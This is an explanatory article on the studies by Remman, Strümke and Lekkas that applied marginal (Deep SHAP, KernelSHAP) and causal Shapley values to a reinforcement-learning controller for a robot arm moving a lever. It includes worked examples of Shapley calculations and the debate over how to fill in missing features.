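# Shapley value explanations of a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning: the lever studies of Remman, Strümke and Lekkas

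## The lever task, the trained controller and the Shapley value

Shapley values divide a result among the contributors who jointly produced it. They come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups that act together for a shared payoff. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence use them to divide a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. Two studies from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim applied them to a neural network that controls a robot arm as it moves a lever, to examine which inputs drive the arm's movements and whether the answer makes physical sense.

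In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained the network and then examined it with SHAP, a family of methods and a software package for approximating Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP gave the arm's joint angles surprisingly little weight. Remman and Lekkas then studied the same task with Inga Strümke. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares ordinary (marginal) Shapley values with causal ones, which also credit a feature for its effects through other features. It circulated as a preprint in November 2021 and appeared at the American Control Conference in 2022.

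The Research Council of Norway funded both studies through EXAIGON, a project on explainable AI that ran from 2020 to 2024. According to NTNU's *EXAIGON* page, the project aimed to develop methods for understanding how black-box models reach their predictions and where they fail, so that industry could use them in critical applications. Remman and Lekkas likewise argued that, without explanations, robot controllers of this kind would probably be limited to toy problems and kept out of safety-critical work.

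### The robot and its task

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step the controller receives a *state*, a list of numbers, called *features*, that describe the situation. For the lever robot, these include the angles of the arm's joints, the current angle of the lever and the *target angle* to which the robot should move the lever. The controller responds with an *action*, here a small movement of the joints and a command to the gripper. The arm and the lever then move into a new state, and the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. In the lever studies the policy is a neural network that serves as the controller.

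The arm is an OpenMANIPULATOR-X from Robotis, with four joints and a gripper. Remman and Lekkas held the first joint still. This joint turns the whole arm about its base, and simple trigonometry gives its correct angle from the lever's position, so leaving it out sped up training with no real loss. A potentiometer (a variable resistor that turns with the lever) measured the real lever's angle.

Each attempt, or *episode*, starts with the lever at a random angle and a random target angle. Both angles are between −1 and 1 rad, roughly 57 degrees to either side of the middle, and must be more than 0.4 rad apart. The reward at each step is −1 if the lever is 0.025 rad (about 1.4 degrees) or more from the target, and 0 if it is closer. An action consists of four numbers. The first three are the desired relative movements of the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints. The gripper opens if the fourth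 is zero or positive and closes if it is negative.

In the 2021 study, the state had 20 entries: the angles and velocities of the joints, the position of the lever's base relative to the arm's base, the distance from the gripper to the lever's base, the lever's angle and the target angle. For the 2022 study, Remman and colleagues cut the state to eight entries, mainly to make the explanations easier to read. These were three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever's base, the lever's angle and the target angle.

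Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards,

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.98 in the 2021 study, makes later rewards count for less. With a reward of −1 per step, this total measures how soon the lever arrives. If the lever reaches the target after $n$ steps and stays there, the total is $-(1-0.98^{n})/0.02$. That comes to about −9.1 for 10 steps, −31.8 for 50 steps and −50 if the lever never arrives. Nothing in the reward concerns how the arm moves the lever, and the policy may push it with a closed gripper or grasp it and pull.

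### How the controller learns

Remman and Lekkas trained the policy with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) presented in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. DDPG trains one network, the critic, to predict the discounted total reward that follows an action in a given state. Each update moves the critic's prediction toward the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step. DDPG also adjusts the weights of a second network, the actor, so that it chooses actions for which the critic predicts a higher reward.

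The actor is the policy, and the critic plays no part in moving the arm once training ends. Both lever studies explain the actor's outputs. The actor is deterministic, so the same state always produces the same action, and Remman and Lekkas chose DDPG partly because they thought such decisions easier to explain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) notes that DDPG tends to overestimate values and is sensitive to settings. Remman and Lekkas acknowledged that a successor algorithm improves on DDPG, but DDPG had worked well on their system, and they did not expect the choice to affect the explanations. That is reasonable as far as the method goes, since Shapley values explain the finished network, however it was trained. A different algorithm could still have produced a network that depended differently on its inputs.

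The reward is a harder problem, because an untrained arm rarely brings a lever within 1.4 degrees of a random target. Nearly every early episode therefore gives a reward of −1 at every step, and the critic has no basis for distinguishing good actions from bad ones. An engineer could instead use a reward that rises as the lever approaches the target, but such rewards are difficult to design well. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, tried several simple ones on a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide or lift objects, and none of them led to successful training. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the object at all.

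Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed hindsight experience replay (HER), which keeps the all-or-nothing reward but changes the recorded goal. In an invented example episode, the lever starts at −0.3 rad and the target is 0.6 rad. The arm misses the lever at first, then catches it and moves it as far as 0.2 rad before time runs out. The table shows four steps of this episode.

| Step | Lever angle after the step | Reward with the original target, 0.6 rad | Reward with the relabelled target, 0.2 rad |
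|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 rad | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.10 rad | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.05 rad | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.20 rad | −1 | 0 |

DDPG records the state, action, reward and next state of every step in a memory called the replay buffer. With the original target, all four records have the same reward, so the critic learns almost nothing from the episode. HER stores a second copy of each record with the target angle changed from 0.6 to 0.2 rad, and recalculates the rewards. Step 4 now counts as a success, and the critic can learn from it that moving the joints this way was good when the lever was at 0.05 rad and the target was 0.2 rad. The critic's prediction for each step builds on its prediction for the next, so the credit then spreads back to steps 3 and 2.

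The substitution is valid because the target affects which actions the policy chooses but not the physics. The same joint movements would have moved the lever to 0.2 rad whatever the target was. The algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen to reach a different target, which DDPG can do. Because the target angle is one of the policy's inputs, what the network learns about reaching 0.2 rad can also help it reach 0.6 rad.

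Remman and Lekkas used the "future" version of HER with $k=4$. For every step stored in the buffer, the program adds four copies, each with a target drawn at random from the lever angles later in the same episode. One record in five therefore keeps the original target. Step 2 in the table could receive 0.05 or 0.20 as its new target. When Andrychowicz and colleagues compared ways of choosing substitute targets, "future" with $k$ equal to 4 or 8 did best, and values above 8 made results worse because too few original records remained.

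Andrychowicz and colleagues found that DDPG alone solved none of their three tasks, while DDPG with HER solved all of them almost perfectly. Remman and Lekkas reported no run of the lever task without HER, so the evidence for its contribution there comes from these earlier experiments on a similar kind of robot. If the arm never touches the lever, HER can relabel the episode only with the angle at which the lever already stood, so the controller learns nothing from it about moving the lever. To speed up training, Remman and Lekkas started a random half of the training episodes with the gripper already grasping the lever. They took the idea from Andrychowicz and colleagues, who had started half of their lifting episodes with the object in the robot's grip.

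### Training in simulation, testing on the real arm

All training took place in simulation. The policy first trained for 1,500 episodes (50 epochs of 30) in PyBullet, a fast simulator that reproduced this task less accurately, and then for 300 more in Gazebo, which is slower but closer to the real equipment. The program added random noise to the policy's actions and occasionally replaced an action with a random one, so the arm would try new movements. The position of the lever's base also changed from episode to episode.

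In the laboratory, the distance between the bases of the arm and the lever did not change, because Remman and Lekkas had fixed both to the same wooden plate. They measured this distance by hand and supplied it to the policy as a constant. The policy received no training on the real arm.

They then ran five test episodes on each platform, using the same five pairs of starting and target angles. In both simulators the lever moved smoothly to the target every time, though somewhat more slowly in Gazebo. Episodes 1 and 5 took longest, as expected, since the gripper had to travel far to reach the lever. The real arm performed less well than the simulated ones.

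| Episode | Initial lever error | Initial distance from gripper to lever | Trouble on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 rad | 0.267 m | None reported |
| 2 | 1.57 rad | 0.176 m | Overshoot, then a missed grasp |
| 3 | 1.03 rad | 0.174 m | Overshoot |
| 4 | 0.44 rad | 0.183 m | Overshoot |
| 5 | 1.15 rad | 0.251 m | None reported |

In Episodes 2, 3 and 4 the arm first moved the lever too far. In Episode 2 it then reached too low while trying to correct the error and gripped the base of the lever. Remman and Lekkas attributed these failures to inaccurate modelling of the lever, and suspected both its dimensions and its friction. They had set the simulated lever's properties by trial and error, and friction is hard to model. Training on the real arm would probably have helped, if they could have made it safe. They also suggested varying the simulated physics between episodes, so that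 the policy would learn to handle a lever with unknown physical properties.

The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and an error in the hand-measured distance is another possible cause. Such an error would give the policy the wrong position for the lever, which might well make the arm grasp in the wrong place. Andrychowicz and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved their lifting policy from simulation to a physical robot. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials because of small errors in the object's estimated position. After they retrained it with noise in the position data, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

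Remman and Lekkas described the real arm's performance as comparable to the simulations for most episodes. That description is generous, since the arm overshot in three of the five episodes, but five episodes are too few to support a success rate. The overshoots occurred in the three episodes in which the gripper started nearest to the lever, which may be a coincidence in so small a sample. The tests do show that the network can control the real arm, with flaws, and that its decisions are worth explaining.

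### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide credit among players who produce something together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. To calculate it, one lets the players join one at a time and averages how much the result changes when a given player joins, over all possible orders.

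*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties have a majority together but none has one alone, so if they join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always completes the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Party C therefore has as much voting power as A or B, with only 2 seats.

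In general, let $N$ be the set of $n$ players and let $v(S)$ be the result that a group $S$ achieves without the others. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the change in value when player $i$ joins the group $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

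To explain a policy, one treats the features as the players and one of the policy's outputs, such as the movement command for the shoulder joint, as the result. The function $v(S)$, the *value function*, becomes the output that one would expect when one knows only the features in $S$. (Reinforcement learning has a value function of its own, the expected future reward that a critic estimates, and the two have nothing to do with each other.) If one knows every feature, $v(N)$ is the policy's actual output. If one knows none, $v(\varnothing)$ is its average output. The Shapley values always add up to the difference:

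$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

Shapley values explain why a particular output differs from the average output. A negative value means that the feature lowered the output.

In an invented example, a policy has only two features, the lever angle and the target angle, and its average shoulder command is 0.1. The expected command is 0.3 given only the lever angle and 0.2 given only the target angle. Given both, the command is 0.8.

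| Order | Change due to lever angle | Change due to target angle |
|---|---|---|
| Lever angle first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Target angle first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.7, the command of 0.8 minus the average of 0.1. Separately, the features account for changes of 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both features are known, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. One would expect this joint effect when the task is to move a lever from one angle to another.

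Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Beechey and colleagues set out as follows. The values must add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Two players who make the same change to every group's result must receive the same value. A player who never changes a group's result must receive zero. If two games are combined by adding their results, with or without weights, the values must combine in the same way. These conditions determine how to divide the credit once every $v(S)$ is known.

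Each of the policy's four outputs needs its own set of Shapley values, so a single time step yields 80 values in the 2021 study and 32 in the 2022 study. The Shapley values for the gripper output explain the number the network produces, but the gripper responds only to whether that number is negative. A feature can therefore have a large Shapley value without changing what the gripper does.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. The formula needs $v(S)$ for every possible set of features at each time step being explained, which means 256 sets per step for a policy with eight features and 1,048,576 for one with twenty. This is one reason both studies relied on the approximations in SHAP.

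## The case for marginal Shapley values, and the 2021 result that raised doubts

The Shapley formula uses $v(S)$ for sets that leave some features out, but a trained network cannot run with inputs missing. The policy in the 2021 study takes 20 numbers as input and cannot produce an output from only 12 of them. Anyone computing Shapley values must therefore decide what output to expect when only some features are known, which Shapley's four conditions do not specify.

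One could train a separate policy for each set of features, but Beechey and colleagues point out that these policies may fail to converge. They would also solve a different problem from the original policy, so they might reveal little about it. Replacing each missing feature with a fixed number, such as zero, is simpler, but a lever angle of zero is an ordinary position in the middle of the lever's range, and the network would respond to it as such. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the choice of replacement strongly affects the result and is often arbitrary. Most methods therefore try many replacement values and average the outputs.

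### Two ways to replace missing features

The marginal method draws the replacements from background data, a set of recorded states, without regard to the known features:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x_S,b^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is one of the policy's outputs, $x_S$ holds the known features' values at the moment being explained, and $b^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $K$ background states. Each term in the sum is the network's output for a hybrid state, which combines the known features' values with values from a background state for the remaining features. The replacement values in each hybrid all come from the same background state, so they are consistent with one another, but the link between the known and unknown features is lost.

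The conditional method keeps that link:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose only the lever angle is known, and it is 0.3 rad. The marginal method takes every background state, changes its lever angle to 0.3 rad and averages the network's outputs. The conditional method averages the outputs only over states in which the lever angle was actually 0.3 rad. The two methods agree if the known features carry no information about the others.

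Conditional values are much harder to calculate than marginal ones, because continuous measurements rarely match exactly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which very few people in a data set will share. Researchers must either pool similar cases or fit a statistical model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model carry over into the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional formula and offered the marginal one as an approximation that assumes the features are independent, an assumption Remman and Lekkas later questioned.

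### The argument for the marginal method

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal formula, which had been treated as an approximation, is the correct one. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers a program receives. The two normally match, but anyone with access to the program can enter any numbers. Bending a robot's elbow also moves its gripper, but a person can change the elbow angle given to the network without changing the gripper distance.

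An explanation of the network, on this view, should describe what its inputs do to its output. That is a causal question, so the known inputs should be set by intervention, which the statistician's operator $do$ denotes. Setting some inputs by hand has no effect on the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. It follows that

$$E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],$$

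which is the marginal formula. The derivation requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, a restriction to which proponents of causal Shapley values object.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which never uses its second input. The two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the calculation for when both are 1.

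| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither input known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference comes from the third row. Anyone who learns that $x_2$ is 1 can infer that $x_1$ is also 1, so the conditional method gives $x_2$, the unused input, half the credit. This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who changes nothing receives zero, because the condition concerns $v$, and $x_2$ does change $v$ under the conditional method. Janzing and colleagues reply that users care whether $f$ depends on a feature.

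They also compared the two methods on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. They took the correct attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and the marginal values came much closer to it. This experiment is weaker evidence than the argument because the benchmark was itself the marginal Shapley value. A formula in Chen and colleagues' survey confirms that the two are equal for a linear model.

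Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends the criticism. In a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is $\rho$, a feature with a coefficient of zero has a conditional Shapley value of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2x_1$, where $x_1$ is that feature's value and $\beta_2$ is the other feature's coefficient. The unused feature therefore gains credit in proportion to the correlation. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats correlation as causation.

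Supporters of the conditional method consider the shared credit useful. Chen and colleagues note that it can reveal when a model relies on a protected characteristic, such as gender, through other features that correlate with it. But it can also mislead, as in one mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index high importance because the index correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for learning how a model uses its inputs, and conditional values for learning what information its output depends on.

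Practice is still divided between conditional and marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal ones. In their work on reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional values.

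### The explanation of Episode 1

Remman and Lekkas used Deep SHAP, a fast way to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. It compares the state being explained with a background state and works backwards through the network from the output, dividing each unit's change in output among its inputs. According to the SHAP package's documentation, it then averages the results over the background states. Chen and colleagues class Deep SHAP as a marginal method with a systematic error.

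An invented example shows where the error comes from. A unit outputs $a+b$ if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In the background state, $a=0$ and $b=-1$, so the output is 0. In the state being explained, $a=2$ and $b=0$, so the output is 2. The sum rises by 3 but the output rises by only 2, so Deep SHAP assigns each input two thirds of its own change: 1.33 for $a$ and 0.67 for $b$. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. The lever policy has three hidden layers of 256 such units, and these errors may add up or cancel out.

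Remman and Lekkas used four of the five test episodes on the real arm as background data and explained the remaining one, Episode 1. They plotted the Shapley values of all 20 features at every time step, with a separate plot for each of the four actions.

The current lever angle and the target angle came out as the most important features. Remman and Lekkas found this reasonable, since the task would be virtually impossible without them. The horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever's base came next. This also made sense, because together with the lever angle they determine where the gripper is relative to the lever. The joint angles contributed little, which surprised Remman and Lekkas, since three of the four actions command those joints to move.

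The choice of background data limits what these values can show. The recorded position of the lever's base was the same in all five episodes, so a hybrid state that takes this position from another episode leaves it unchanged. Its marginal Shapley value is therefore zero, however strongly the network depends on it. Each of the four background episodes has a single target angle, so the target angle's importance is measured against only four alternatives.

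### States that the arm cannot be in

Remman and Lekkas gave a possible reason for the surprise: SHAP assumes that features are independent, and in most robotic systems they may not be. They took this concern from Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values are generally unsuited to measuring feature importance and advises against using them outside narrow settings.

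The lever robot violates the assumption in a simple way. Let $q$ stand for the joint angles, $g(q)$ for the position of the gripper that they produce, and $p$ for the position of the lever's base. The displacement from the gripper to the base is then

$$d=p-g(q).$$

In the laboratory $p$ was constant, so the joint angles determined $d$. Suppose the arm is folded back at one moment, with its gripper 20 cm from the lever's base, and stretched out at another, with the gripper 5 cm away. A hybrid state can combine the folded arm's joint angles with the stretched arm's distance. The arm could never be in that state, but the network's response to it still counts toward the Shapley values.

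How much this matters depends on what the network does with such inputs. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) built an artificial loan model in which it matters a great deal. The model has two inputs, age and life stage, and age determines life stage. For every applicant who could exist, the prediction depends only on whether the applicant is over 50. They added a term that takes effect only for impossible applicants, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". KernelSHAP, another marginal method, produced impossible combinations for 31.8% of the feature sets it evaluated. Strengthening the added term shifted more credit to life stage, even though life stage makes no difference to the prediction for any real applicant.

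Lee and colleagues designed that model to misbehave on impossible inputs, and they acknowledge that the frequency of such inputs does not by itself show that explanations change. A defender of the marginal method could add that the model's formula contains life stage, so crediting life stage describes the formula accurately. Rozenfeld regards impossible combinations, such as a child under 16 with a driver's licence, as a practical problem with how models extrapolate, which users can partly fix. The two camps disagree about whether an explanation should cover a model's response to inputs that can never occur.

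The lever policy's training may have reduced the problem. The lever's base moved between simulated episodes, so the network was trained on the same joint angles with many different distances. Some of the laboratory hybrids may therefore have resembled ordinary training states with the lever in another place, though nobody has tested this inference. The resemblance would be incomplete because the state also includes $p$, which keeps its laboratory value in every hybrid and so is inconsistent with the other values. This inconsistency could make the network respond unpredictably if it relied on $p$, but would hardly affect a network that made little use of it.

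It is also unclear whether impossible states would make the joint angles look less important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the best-known complaint, by Aas, Jullum and Løland, that marginal sampling gives implausibly large values to highly correlated features, but the puzzling values in the lever study were small. Remman and Lekkas suggested only that correlations between the features may have made the approximation less accurate. They did not calculate conditional values for comparison or show that the SHAP values were wrong.

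### The network may have relied on the distances

The low values may also be correct. During training, the joint angles alone did not determine how far the gripper was from the lever's base. The distances gave that information directly, which made them useful for learning to reach the lever. Under Janzing and colleagues' argument, small marginal values for the joint angles would then describe the network accurately, even if they seem odd to an engineer.

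It would still be surprising if the network ignored the joint angles altogether. The same small turn of the elbow moves the gripper in different directions depending on how the arm is bent. The two distances do not fully determine the arm's posture, because an arm with three moving joints can often reach the same point in several ways. A policy without the joint angles would probably move less accurately. But the network could make modest use of them and still depend mainly on the distances, which would fit the 2021 ranking.

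A higher conditional Shapley value for the joint angles would match the engineer's intuition, but it would not show that the network uses them. The joint angles determined the distances in the laboratory, so the conditional method would probably give the angles a substantial share of the credit even if the network never used them, just as it credits $x_2$ in the example above.

In the second lever study, Remman and colleagues observed that the joint angles and the distances contain much of the same information, and KernelSHAP again generally assigned more importance to the distances. KernelSHAP does not use Deep SHAP's layer-by-layer shortcut, so that shortcut is less likely to have caused the pattern. However, both methods use the same kind of hybrid states, so their agreement cannot rule out a distortion from impossible states.

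## The case for causal Shapley values, and the 2022 comparison

The second lever study set KernelSHAP beside a method that fills in missing features differently. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed this method to take account of how features affect one another in the real world. Their value function is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues derived the marginal formula from the same expression by intervening on the numbers that enter the network, where setting one input leaves the others unchanged. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the features themselves, as if someone had bent the robot's real elbow to a given angle, so everything that depends on the elbow also changes.

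The conditional method treats a known feature as observed, which also differs from setting it. Someone who notices warm weather can infer that it is probably summer, but warming the air would not change the season. The causal method therefore uses a known feature to fill in the missing ones only if it affects them.

### A joint angle that the policy ignores

A small example, modeled on one by Heskes and colleagues, shows the consequences. A policy has two inputs, a joint angle $x_1$ and a distance $x_2$, measured as deviations from their averages, so both average 0. The policy's output is $f=2x_2$, which ignores the joint angle. In the state being explained, both inputs equal 1. In the recorded data, the distance averages 0.8 when the joint angle is 1.

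The data alone are not enough to determine why the joint angle and the distance are correlated. If the joint angle affects the distance, setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the expected distance to 0.8 and the expected output to 1.6. If instead the distance affects the joint angle, setting $x_1$ leaves the expected distance at its average of 0.

| | Marginal | Causal, if $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | Causal, if $x_2$ affects $x_1$ |
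|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither input known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ with only $x_1$ known | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| $v$ with only $x_2$ known | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $v$ with both known | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |

In the middle column, the joint angle adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.8. The distance adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, which averages to 1.2. Conditional Shapley values would be 0.8 and 1.2 whichever variable influenced the other, because observing the joint angle is equally informative about the distance in both cases.

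Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. Suppose that the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ joins them, and $R$ contains the features that are still missing. The direct effect is

$$E\bigl[f(x_{S\cup i},X_R)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]-E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{R\cup i})\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

This is the change in the expected output when feature $i$'s value enters the network but the missing features keep the distribution they had before. The indirect effect is the further change when the missing features respond to feature $i$:

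$$E\bigl[f(x_{S\cup i},X_R)\mid do(X_{S\cup i}=x_{S\cup i})\bigr]-E\bigl[f(x_{S\cup i},X_R)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, and averaging each over all orders splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part. On the real arm, bending the elbow changes the elbow angle that the policy receives, which can have a direct effect. It also moves the gripper, which changes the distances the policy receives and produces an indirect effect.

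In the example, the joint angle's contribution of 0.8 is entirely indirect, and the distance's contribution of 1.2 is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part because their calculation treats the missing features as unaffected by the known ones.

### The reply to Janzing and colleagues

Janzing and colleagues separate a program's inputs from the real features. Heskes and colleagues chose not to, because the people who read explanations tend to think in causal terms and often explain an event by a cause several steps back. Marginal values give such a root cause no credit if it acts only through other features. For instance, a genetic marker could strongly influence a prediction through a patient's symptoms and still receive a marginal value near zero.

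They also appealed to Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an outcome by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and what counts as normal depends on the circumstances.

Heskes and colleagues illustrated this with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date, the season and the weather. They compared a day in October 2012 with one in December, both about 13 °C, which is cool for October but warm for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, in nearly the same way. Causal values attributed them to both season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed.

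Heskes and colleagues did not test whether users would find the causal account more helpful, and they called for user studies.

Janzing and Blöbaum accept causal Shapley values for some purposes. With Jung, Kasiviswanathan and others, they co-wrote *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, which proposes do-Shapley values as a measure of how much each cause contributes to a quantity of interest. In *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* (2025), Bucur, who had worked on the 2020 paper with Heskes, likewise recommends interventional distributions for explaining the causal process that generates the data.

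### How a causal ordering changes the calculation

Few users could supply a complete causal model of their system. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask only for a causal ordering, a list of groups of features in which earlier groups may affect later ones. The program goes through the groups in order and draws each group's missing features from their distribution given the values in earlier groups. It never uses values from a later group to draw features in an earlier one.

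Remman and colleagues specified four groups for the lever robot:

1. the target angle
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever's base
4. the lever angle

Most of this ordering follows from the mechanics. The joints position the gripper, its position determines the distances, and the gripper moves the lever. Bucur mentions later projects that estimated the causal relations from data, including one on a tunnel boring machine. For a robot arm, however, an engineer can write down many of these relations from the design.

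Suppose only the joint angles are known. KernelSHAP takes the distance values from a background state, even if they do not fit the arm's posture. Causal SHAP draws distances that do fit, at least roughly, so the joint angles already supply much of the information the distances would add, and credit moves from the distances to the joint angles.

When only the distances are known, causal SHAP draws the joint angles without regard to them, as KernelSHAP does, because changing a distance, for example by sliding the lever's base along the table, would not bend the arm. It can still combine a folded arm with the distance that belongs to a stretched one, so it reduces the problem of impossible states but does not remove it.

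The ordering does not specify how features within a group are related. Setting one feature changes another in its group if the two affect each other, but not if they vary together because of a hidden common cause. In the worked example, the Shapley values would be 0 and 2 with a hidden common cause, and 0.8 and 1.2 with mutual interaction.

Remman and colleagues assumed mutual interaction in every group. When only the shoulder angle is known, causal SHAP therefore samples elbow and wrist angles that usually occur with it, and the shoulder receives some credit for their effects. This assumption is debatable because the policy commands each joint separately, and turning the shoulder does not bend the elbow. The joint angles probably vary together mostly because the policy coordinates them, which is closer to a common cause than to mutual interaction.

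The program also needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Heskes and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution, in which the expected value of one feature changes linearly with another, but a gripper's position depends on the sines and cosines of the joint angles. Remman adapted their R program to Python for the lever study. If the Python version kept the normal distribution, some of the distances it sampled would have matched the arm's posture poorly.

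### The 2022 experiment

Remman and colleagues trained the policy much as in the first study, but with eight features instead of 20. The smaller state omitted the position of the lever's base, which had been inconsistent with the other values in many of the earlier hybrid states. They then ran 15 episodes on the real arm and chose three moments to explain, one from Episode 1 and two from Episode 3.

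They removed the episodes with these moments and used the rest as background data. The preprint's sentence about the split is garbled, but it appears to mean that Episode 2 and Episodes 4 to 15 formed the background. That would be 13 background episodes, compared with four in 2021, and would give a wider range of target angles.

KernelSHAP and causal SHAP used the same background data and explained the same network. KernelSHAP runs the network with many sets of known features and fits a linear model to the results, with one on-or-off variable per feature. It weights the sets so that the fitted coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Causal SHAP differs only in how it draws values for the missing features, so differences between the two methods' explanations should come mainly from the causal assumptions.

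In one sentence of the preprint, Remman and colleagues also mistakenly write that marginal values show only indirect effects. In the abstract of the accepted version, they state that KernelSHAP represents only direct effects, which agrees with the derivation by Heskes and colleagues.

The results are force plots, which show how far each feature pushes an output up or down from its average. Each figure contains four plots, one for each action.

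### Pushing the lever

In Episode 1 the arm pushed the lever towards the target with its gripper closed. Remman and colleagues chose a time step in the middle of the push. For the gripper command, all but one of the features had negative values under both methods, and negative values favoured keeping the gripper closed. For the three joint movements, the gripper opening had the smallest value under both methods, so it mattered little to how the arm should move.

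The two methods gave similar values to the lever angle and the target angle. Causal SHAP gave the lever angle a slightly lower value, which Remman and colleagues attributed to its place at the end of the ordering, but the lever angle was still among the most important features.

The methods differed more over the arm's position. Causal SHAP generally gave higher values to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP to the two distances. Remman and colleagues also attributed this difference to the ordering, in which the joint angles come before the distances. They preferred the causal result, arguing that the joint angles should be among the most important features because three of the actions move the joints, and it is difficult to control something without knowing where it is. Only the joint angles give the arm's orientation, and only the distances give the lever's position relative to the arm.

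That argument is about what a good controller needs. As the worked example showed, we cannot confirm from the causal values that this network uses the joint angles.

### Grasping the lever

The second moment was the time step in Episode 3 when the gripper grasped the lever. Here the gripper opening was no longer the least important feature. Remman and colleagues suggested that the policy needed this feature to detect that the gripper still had to close.

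The most awkward result of the comparison was for the lever angle, which had considerable weight under KernelSHAP but the lowest values overall under causal SHAP. Remman and colleagues called the low values curious, because the lever's position should matter a great deal to an arm that has to grasp it. They thought causal SHAP had probably attributed some of the lever angle's contribution to features earlier in the ordering.

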